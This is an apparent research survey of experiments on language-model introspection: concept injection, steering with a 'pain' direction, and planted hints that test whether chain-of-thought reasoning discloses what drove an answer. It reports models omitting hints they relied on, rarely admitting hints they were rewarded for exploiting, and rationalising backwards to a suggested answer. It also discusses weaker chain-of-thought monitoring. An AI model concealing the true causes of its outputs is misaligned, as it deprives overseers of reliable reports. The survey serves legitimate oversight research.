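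Whether the model noticed the concept depended on the layer and strength of the injection. Claude Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing when the injection was weak, and when it was too strong, the concept took over the answer. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Strengths of 2 and 4 on Lindsey's scale worked best, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

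Another Claude model graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept, since otherwise the model could have noticed the odd word in its own text. In one failed answer, the model called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters" and only then reported something strange. In another, after an injection of "ocean", it denied any injected thought but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

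Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. Even a successful answer may contain confabulation. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing, but the experiment can't check whether they did.

Anthropic's public models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

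(1 − f)ⁿ

With n = 100, this falls below 5% once f exceeds about 3%, so the true rate is probably below about 3%. A 20% success rate is far higher.

Lindsey also considered whether the model reports a detection only because doing so gives it an opportunity to talk about the concept. He changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept when it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. The results depended more on whether the prompt explained the experiment. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

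### Making the model accept a word it was forced to say

Another of Lindsey's experiments doesn't mention injections to the model. It uses prefilling, in which an operator writes part of the model's answer for it. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word, "bread", as the answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally called it an accident.

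He then injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, before the forced answer. The model now often said that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have the same effect. So the model judges whether it meant the answer using both the text and its activations from before the answer, which would normally reflect what it was about to say.

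Injection worked best here at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

In this case, the model's claim is grounded but inaccurate. The claim depends on an internal state that resembles an intention to say "bread", but the operator chose the word. Someone who can edit a model's activations can therefore get the model to say it intended words it did not choose.

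### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, March 2026) separated the two. It tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so true false-alarm rates of up to about 10% and 6% remain plausible. The detection rates exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause. They also vary between runs. In the comparison trials for a later experiment, Qwen's rate was at most 36.6%.

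Qwen named the concept correctly at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%. These rates can be compared with Lindsey's 20% because he also required the right name.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it, and then guess. They think correct guesses occur because the injection also makes the model more likely to say the injected word.

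Three further experiments support this account:

- In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." When the researchers replaced this with the injected concept, such as "Bread.", correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Naming gained more at every layer in both models.
- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, detection barely changed. But Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers.
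- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average, as if the injection needed time to overcome the habit of saying "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a well-known theory of human introspection, in which people do notice that something has happened in their minds but make up an explanation of what it was. An operator who reads "I detect an injected thought about apples" could therefore learn reliably that a concept was injected, but nothing about which one.

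### How a "no" becomes a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind noticing injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They injected 500 concepts and analyzed the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, which replace those layers with components that are easier to interpret.

Some components, which the researchers call gates, push the model to answer "No" and are most active when nothing is injected. Earlier in the model, hundreds of thousands of other components, called evidence carriers, each respond to certain kinds of disturbance and make the gates less active. One responds to geological terms and becomes active when "granite" is injected, while others respond to interjections in informal text. No small group of evidence carriers is essential, but removing the influence of all of them roughly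 doubled the activity of the most important gate.

When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into an undisturbed one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates mattered much less for naming. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim of detection, it named the concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates. Detection also worked best with injections in the middle layers, whereas naming improved with injections towards the end of the model. This fits the split that Lederman and Mahowald found.

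The ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones comes from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues traced the ability to a stage of training in OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, produced the ability. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, did not.

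The table shows how often different versions of OLMo claimed a detection on injected trials, minus how often they did so on control trials.

| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Published version after fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Published version after DPO | +9.8 points |
| DPO repeated by the researchers | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |
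| Further imitation of the preferred answers | −13.5 points |

The ability still appeared when the researchers removed any one subject from the preference data. They don't know why comparing answers produces the ability.

Post-training also seems to weaken this ability. Models that refuse harmful requests have a direction in their activations that drives refusals. When the researchers removed this direction from Gemma, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses correct reports of injected ones.

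### Whether injection just makes "yes" more likely

A simpler explanation is that any disturbance makes a model more likely to say "yes". Macar and colleagues cite tests by Victor Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injection increased the model's tendency to say "yes" to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as to the question about injected thoughts.

Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. The model did not say "yes" any more often. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the real one, such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" to this as often as to the question about itself, so its detections at those layers may be weak evidence that it noticed the concept. At other layers, it said "yes" more often about itself, but it still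 gave some strange answers. At one layer and injection strength, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as if it had hands.

Macar and colleagues tested whether detection depends on a single direction that favors "yes". Take the vectors a and b for two concepts, and let d be the supposed "yes" direction. Injecting a − b pushes the model along d by (a − b)·d. Injecting b − a pushes it by

(b − a)·d = −(a − b)·d

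which is equally far the other way. If d were all that mattered, at most one of the two injections could produce a detection. Yet for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both did. For pairs of concepts that the model usually missed, the figure was 3.2%.

This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but the injection might still make the model less certain of its answers. An injection in either direction could then change a weak "no". A question with an obvious answer wouldn't reveal this, because the model could become much less certain and still give the same answer.

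In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) therefore included questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. They measured how much an injection raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would answer "yes". For questions with obvious answers, the change was below 0.2 percentage points. For the confusing ones, it was as much as 25.8 points, compared with at most 39.1 for the question about injected thoughts. With some prompts, the probability rose more for the confusing questions than for the one about injected thoughts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the model wasn't reacting to just any disturbance. But its uncertainty about the answers could still explain part of the result.

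The best way to avoid both problems is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes" or "no", such as which concept the researcher injected or where.

### An ability that the written answers hide

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. By then, the only traces were in the stored information about earlier tokens that attention uses, so the model could not be reacting to an injection that was still happening.

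With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone judging the model by its answers would conclude that it couldn't detect injections. The probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without when the prompt included a document that explained how information about earlier activations could reach the answer and quoted the summary of Lindsey's study.

The logit lens showed that the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, and that the last few layers then reduced it sharply. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their much larger models answered "no". In the middle layers, the injection often raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

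Explaining the mechanism doesn't always help. The same document reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen did best, at 84%, when meaningless filler text came before a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. A negative result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

The model also held some information about which concept it had received. The researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, of information. The best prompt yielded 1.66 bits, again read from a layer near the end. The model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

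This seems to conflict with the claim that models don't know what they have detected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of "programming" may remain in the model and influence its choice without the model recognizing it as injected. The numbered list complicates this explanation, because a push to say "programming" doesn't directly produce its number, but the trace could still draw the model's attention to that item. So the model can use information about the concept, but the experiment doesn't show that this information is part of what it detects.

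### An injected thought or an odd prompt

A model that detects something unusual may not know where it came from. Lindsey's prompt offers only two possibilities, an injected thought or none, and the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which, without changing the model's activations, they told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

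When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could only choose between "injected thought" and "nothing", they detected injections and rarely raised false alarms on ordinary trials. But they often reported an injected thought when the prompt was odd and nothing had been injected. Given a third option, "the text was manipulated", Llama still chose an injection most of the time and performed close to chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version after doing fairly well on the original.

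Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they falsely told Qwen that somebody had retrained its weights to favor a concept. Qwen detected injections about as well as when they described the experiment accurately. These models apparently can't tell what kind of interference they are reporting.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. When Lindsey injected a concept over a sentence, those models could often name the concept when asked for a thought and copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. This shows that they could keep the concept separate from the text, rather than simply misreading it, when the prompt told them which of the two to report.

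A model that reports an injection whenever a user writes an obsessive prompt would raise too many false alarms for an operator who wants a warning of tampering, even if it never raised one on an ordinary prompt.

### Asking where the injection is

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with one about location. Their prompt contained ten labeled tokens. They injected a concept at one of these tokens or didn't inject one at all, and the model had to answer with that token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the answer from text it had already written.

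| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. A general push towards "yes" can't explain these results, because it wouldn't favor the correct position over the other nine. Random vectors of the same length didn't work, and neither did putting the concept words in the text. But the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests, so accuracy on arbitrary concepts would be lower. The labels also affected the results. With the digits in random order, Llama correctly said "none" in only 13% of undisturbed trials.

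Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position at all. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help choose the position. To separate these roles, the researchers took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%. When the researchers left the gate heads' outputs unchanged, the models often answered "none", even though the router heads' outputs still carried the location.

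The study also suggests why models detect some concepts more easily than others. An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector at each earlier token. An injection changes the key by some amount Δk, which directly changes the head's attention score for that token by

Δk · q / √n = ‖Δk‖ ‖q‖ cos θ / √n

where n is the number of entries in each vector and θ is the angle between the change and the query. A large change at right angles to the query has no direct effect on the score. In the gate heads, the main change to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for concepts that the models located well as for those they located badly. But the part of it that lay along the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. Detection thus depends partly on whether the model is set up to read a change, and not only on the size of the change.

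Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head was critical and that the feed-forward layers contributed most. The two results don't necessarily conflict. To report a location, a model has to move information from one token position to another, which only attention can do. Zou and colleagues also did not study the feed-forward layers. Both groups found one mechanism that determines whether the model reports a change and another that supplies the details.

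### Pain states that go unreported

Detecting that a random word is out of place has little practical value. Reporting a state that was making the model's behavior worse would be more useful. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this with a "pain" direction that Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had found in open models. The direction separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Its name doesn't imply that the models suffer.

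Ferrara added the direction while a model read an ordinary task and wrote its answer. He then asked the model whether anything had changed, with pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing as the possible answers. A steered model may write strange text and infer its state from it. To measure this effect, he also gave the model the same altered text without adding the direction. Only reports beyond those that the text alone produces can come from the activations themselves.

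Under nearly every combination of wording and strength, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B never named pain. The highest count was 4 out of 120 trials, and the text alone produced 3 out of 120. The larger Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials, half of which used a version further trained not to deny having feelings.

The models' activations contained the information needed to report the state. Just before the model answered, a linear probe could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, and brief training enabled models to name the state. Adding the pain direction also changed what the models did. Ferrara let Qwen2.5-32B choose between a button that would delete a user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs without an added direction, but did so in 80% of trials with the pain direction, 29% with a sadness direction and 23% with a random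 one.

The behavioral effect is less specific to pain than this comparison suggests. When the alternative to deleting the photographs was a switch that did nothing, pain and sadness had the same effect, at 56% each. In related tests, where the harmful button promised relief, the choice depended heavily on which button the prompt described first. But even if the direction only makes the model careless, the model doesn't report that anything is wrong.

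"Pain" may be the wrong word for this state. With the direction active, Llama described itself as guilty or stupid and never mentioned physical pain. That might explain why the models didn't choose "pain" from the list, but it doesn't explain why they said nothing had changed. Without the extra training, Qwen2.5-32B gave this answer in all 17,640 of its reports.

Ferrara also kept the direction active during the question and the answer. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of trials, but it also called a neutral passage attributed to someone else painful 38.3% of the time. The direction made Llama talk about pain regardless of the subject, so its statements about itself carried no extra information.

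These experiments cover models of up to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than those Lederman and Mahowald used. Ferrara's questions also didn't explain how a model might detect an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that such an explanation made a large difference to a similar Qwen model. Results might therefore improve with a different prompt or a stronger model. Still, a model can answer "nothing changed" while a strong, readable state affects its choices, so that answer alone is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

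### From injected states to natural ones

Developers sometimes steer a model during a safety evaluation so that it doesn't suspect it is being tested. If the model can detect the steering, that may itself make it suspicious. Injecting concepts is the right test for this purpose because it directly measures this risk.

Drawing conclusions about states that arise on their own is much harder. Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or normal use. An injected "ocean" has nothing to do with the conversation, and the model may be detecting that mismatch. A natural state usually fits its context. For example, if a user has asked for feedback and the model is trying to please them, that state may fit the conversation, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies would not react to it. A model could therefore be very good at detecting injections and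 still be unable to report its motives.

The opposite error is also possible. A model that misses an injected state might still report a natural one, because it can mention what caused the natural state, such as an insult earlier in the conversation. But the report might come from rereading the insult, which an outsider could also do.

Two of the existing experiments come closer to natural conditions. In the forced-word test, the model normally compares the word with activations it produced itself, and the injection only reveals this comparison. In the Jacobian lens experiment, the researchers changed "soccer" to "rugby", altering a choice the model had already made instead of adding an unrelated concept.

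Researchers could also remove states instead of adding them. They could find a conversation in which a model says it is unsure of an answer, locate the direction that represents this uncertainty, and subtract it from the activations while leaving the text unchanged. If the model still says it is unsure, the report probably came from the text or from habit. If the report disappears, they would need to check that subtracting other directions of the same size doesn't have the same effect, and that the model hasn't merely become less likely to use the word "unsure". A report that passed these checks would be grounded in a state the model had produced itself.

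## Comparing a model's stated reasons with the causes of its decisions

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they chose something, and that the reasons they give resemble what an outside observer would guess. In one of their experiments, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

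Researchers can test a language model's explanations in a similar way. They change one factor, check whether the decision changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions the factor. Unlike a shopper, a model can answer the same question as if for the first time, both with and without the factor, so researchers can test single decisions. This counterfactual test usually changes only the prompt, unlike concept injection, so the model's decision has an ordinary cause and researchers don't need access to its activations.

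### Planting a hint

Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions. The model first answers the plain question. It then answers again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researchers treat the hint as the cause, and another model reads the chain of thought to judge whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is

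acknowledgment rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

Researchers usually call this the faithfulness rate, but it measures only whether the explanation leaves out one known cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a stricter standard, in which a chain of thought is faithful only if each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the steps include every important cause, and the reasoning is sound.

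Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose B even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

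Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. When training rewarded a model for exploiting such hints, the model used them more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

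A hint can also shape the individual steps of a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite an example from the study that traced how Claude added 36 and 59. In this example, the model was given a problem involving a cosine, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which led to 4. Tracing the computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would give that answer. A reader who didn't check the cosine would have thought the model had calculated it.

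### Newer measurements

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the Anthropic test on twelve open models. Five of the six hints were written statements, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The sixth put the suggested answer first in the list, which rarely had any effect. Young used two methods to measure whether the models acknowledged the written hints. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the cases where it found none.

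| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

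By Sonnet's judgment, models were most open about hints that involved breaking rules and least open about social pressure. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to size. The expert hint had the second-lowest rate by Sonnet's judgment but the highest by the phrase search, probably because the search counted any mention of the professor. The two methods also ranked models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the phrase search and seventh by Sonnet's judgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that a single faithfulness figure doesn't describe an objective property of a model.

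The same problem affects the comparison with earlier work. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a less strict judge or updates to the model could explain the difference. Other researchers who repeated the test also got a much higher figure than Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, but got one close to Anthropic's with the much older Claude 3 Opus.

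One transcript shows why judges disagree. DeepSeek-R1 worked through a contract law question, arrived at B, and wrote that the metadata confirmed this. Claude 3 Opus judged that the reasoning depended on the hint, while Opus 4.8 judged that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway. But the question was in this part of the test only because DeepSeek-R1 had given a different answer without the hint. The transcript can't show whether the hint steered the legal analysis or DeepSeek-R1 did better on its second try.

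The same researchers tested thirty models in all, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All thirty followed some wrong hints, although Anthropic had reported that its models since Claude 4 follow hints too rarely for the test to still work on them. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged it. However, the newest commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out an acknowledgment that appears in the full text.

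All thirty acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without help. A model may discuss a wrong hint more because the hint conflicts with its own reasoning. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This pattern is mildly encouraging for oversight, since harmful influences are the most important ones to detect.

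The final answer shown to the user is less informative than the reasoning. In Young's study, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but the model was only prompted to select an answer, so there was little reason for the response to include an explanation of how it was reached.

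### What an unmentioned hint shows

Written reasoning that leaves out a hint may still have contributed to the model's answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that models write what helps them solve the problem, which may not include mentioning the hint. The hint can still bias the steps as the model writes them, and those steps then lead to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) supports this by showing that unmentioned hints can affect the answer through the chain of thought. In some models, more than half of the chains labelled unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests. Giving models more computation when they answer also made them mention hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

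Such a chain is partly grounded but incomplete. It is a poor guide to what the model would do without the hint, which an auditor looking for bias wants to know. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on the written text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

Models fail to mention hints mainly when the hints are easy to use. In one test, eleven models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. When using the hint required a calculation, they did this barely more often than chance would predict, presumably because they had to write the calculation down. This protection may weaken. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

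Activations can reveal a hint's influence earlier than the text does. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes before the model had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether it would use the hint, and did so as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues read the model's internal state at each token of its reasoning with a Jacobian-based method, and train a classifier on these readings to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

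### Ratings that change when the task doesn't

A self-report can also fail by changing when what it is supposed to describe stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for this failure. Each model had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With every action, the model also had to describe its state and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

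The models could use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and returning them to baseline. It did nothing except report success. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. In one case, Opus went from "frustrated", rated 5, to "cautiously optimistic", rated 3. No model completed the task in any of the 200 runs.

A model might use the soothing tool when its rating is unusually high and about to fall anyway. To test for this, Szeider gave the models a neutral tool in other runs, one that only checked the system's status. Ratings fell by 0 to 0.57 points after models used the neutral tool, depending on the model. They fell more after the soothing tool in all four models, but for GPT-5.1 the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

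The promise in the tool's description produced the whole effect even when the tool returned a neutral message. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool, while Opus stopped using it.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, without any change in their internal state. Or the description may have changed that state and the ratings may have accurately reflected the change, as when a patient feels less pain after taking a sugar pill. Either way, the ratings are a poor measure of how the task is going, but they are unfaithful reports of the model's state only under the first interpretation. The experiment can't rule out the second because it held the task constant but not the activations. Researchers could look for a direction in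 the activations that tracks the ratings, check whether the activations shift along it when the model reads the tool's description, and then prevent that shift to see whether the ratings still fall.

### Giving a model preferences with known weights

Hint studies show whether an explanation mentions a cause, but not how accurately it describes the cause's influence. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured this accuracy by training models to have preferences with known numerical values.

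The researchers used 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes. A program gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 and worked out which condo Macbeth would prefer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character but never showed the models the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense to guess the weights.

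Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the hidden weights are 80 for floor area, −60 for ceiling height, 40 for light, −20 for walkability and 10 for quiet. With every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, condo A is ahead of condo B by 0.5 on floor area and 0.6 on ceiling height. It is behind by 0.3 on light and 0.5 on quiet, and they tie on walkability. A's total advantage is

80 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.3 − 20 × 0 − 10 × 0.5 = −13

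so Macbeth prefers B.

After training on such choices, the model chooses between new pairs of condos. The researchers then find the weights b₁ to b₅ that best fit its choices, using

P(model chooses A) = σ(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₅d₅)

where the d's are A's advantages on the five attributes and σ is the logistic function. In separate conversations, where the model can't see its earlier choices, they ask how heavily it weighs each attribute, and average the answers. The result might be:

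| Attribute | Hidden weight | Fitted to the model's choices | Stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | −50 | −20 |
| Light | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Walkability | −20 | −30 | −40 |
| Quiet | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The report should match the fitted weights, because these describe what the model does, whether or not it learned exactly what the researchers intended. Both the fitted and the stated weights average 10. Subtracting 10 from each leaves (70, −60, 20, −40, 10) and (50, −30, 40, −50, −10), and their correlation is

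r = (70 × 50 + 60 × 30 + 20 × 40 + 40 × 50 − 10 × 10) / √(10,600 × 7,600) ≈ 0.89

Each of the two numbers under the root is the sum of the squares of one list. A correlation of 1 would mean the stated weights rise and fall exactly in proportion to the fitted ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a model that stated every weight at half its true size would also score 1.

Across all 100 characters, the correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the original models couldn't guess the weights. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned something about their new preferences that they could put into numbers.

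Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to give the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation reported in people is about 0.80, although other studies, including Nisbett and Wilson's, found people less accurate.

The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model may use common sense both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to state the weights, which an outsider could also do.

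Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because the fine-tuning may have taught the choices and the descriptions separately. Researchers have to look inside the model to rule out this causal bypass.

### Accurate reports that appear late in training

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family, training them only on choices and never on reports. They froze each model's original weights and trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to its layers.

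The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the hidden weights well before it learned to report the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between the hidden weights and those fitted to its choices was 0.82, but the correlation between its fitted and stated weights was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

This didn't happen in every model. All the Qwen3 models learned to choose well, but in the standard training runs only the largest model's reports recovered at all. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so they tended to state the reverse of their preferences. The researchers can't fully explain this. In Google's Gemma-4, accurate reports appeared only in the 31-billion-parameter version. In some runs, reports and choices improved together without a delay, and in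 others the reports stayed inaccurate.

The tests above required an immediate answer. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason in writing first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. So early in training, the model may have had information about its preferences that it couldn't use in an immediate answer, or it may have inferred the weights by working through hypothetical choices in its written reasoning.

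To find where the model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of its 64 layers. The removals affected the later version five or six layers earlier than the version from step 1,000, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. This could matter because the layers that turn knowledge into a stated number can't use a preference that enters the computation after them.

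A further experiment tested this by controlling where the model could store its preferences. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with adapters in all 40 layers chose well, but its reports were inaccurate. When the researchers trained adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports were much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the reports were at or below chance. Training fewer weights therefore doesn't explain the improvement. This experiment is better evidence than the removals because changing the location changed the accuracy of the reports.

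### Whether choosing and reporting use the same components

To test whether accurate reports share a source with the choices they describe, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. They built each pair from the versions at training steps 1,000 and 3,000, and taught both the same new character's preferences using identical data and a second, smaller adapter. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported accurately, with a correlation above 0.9, compared with below 0.3 for the other.

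They then estimated how much each component of the small adapter contributed to each task. They raised the adapter's strength from zero to full in seven steps and calculated how much each component's output affected the model's answer. This gives a list of scores a for choosing and a list b for reporting. Their similarity is

similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 if there is no overlap. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

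Shared components are evidence that a model's self-description is grounded, because changing them should change both the description and the model's choices. If the model had learned the two separately, changing the components behind its choices would leave the description as it was.

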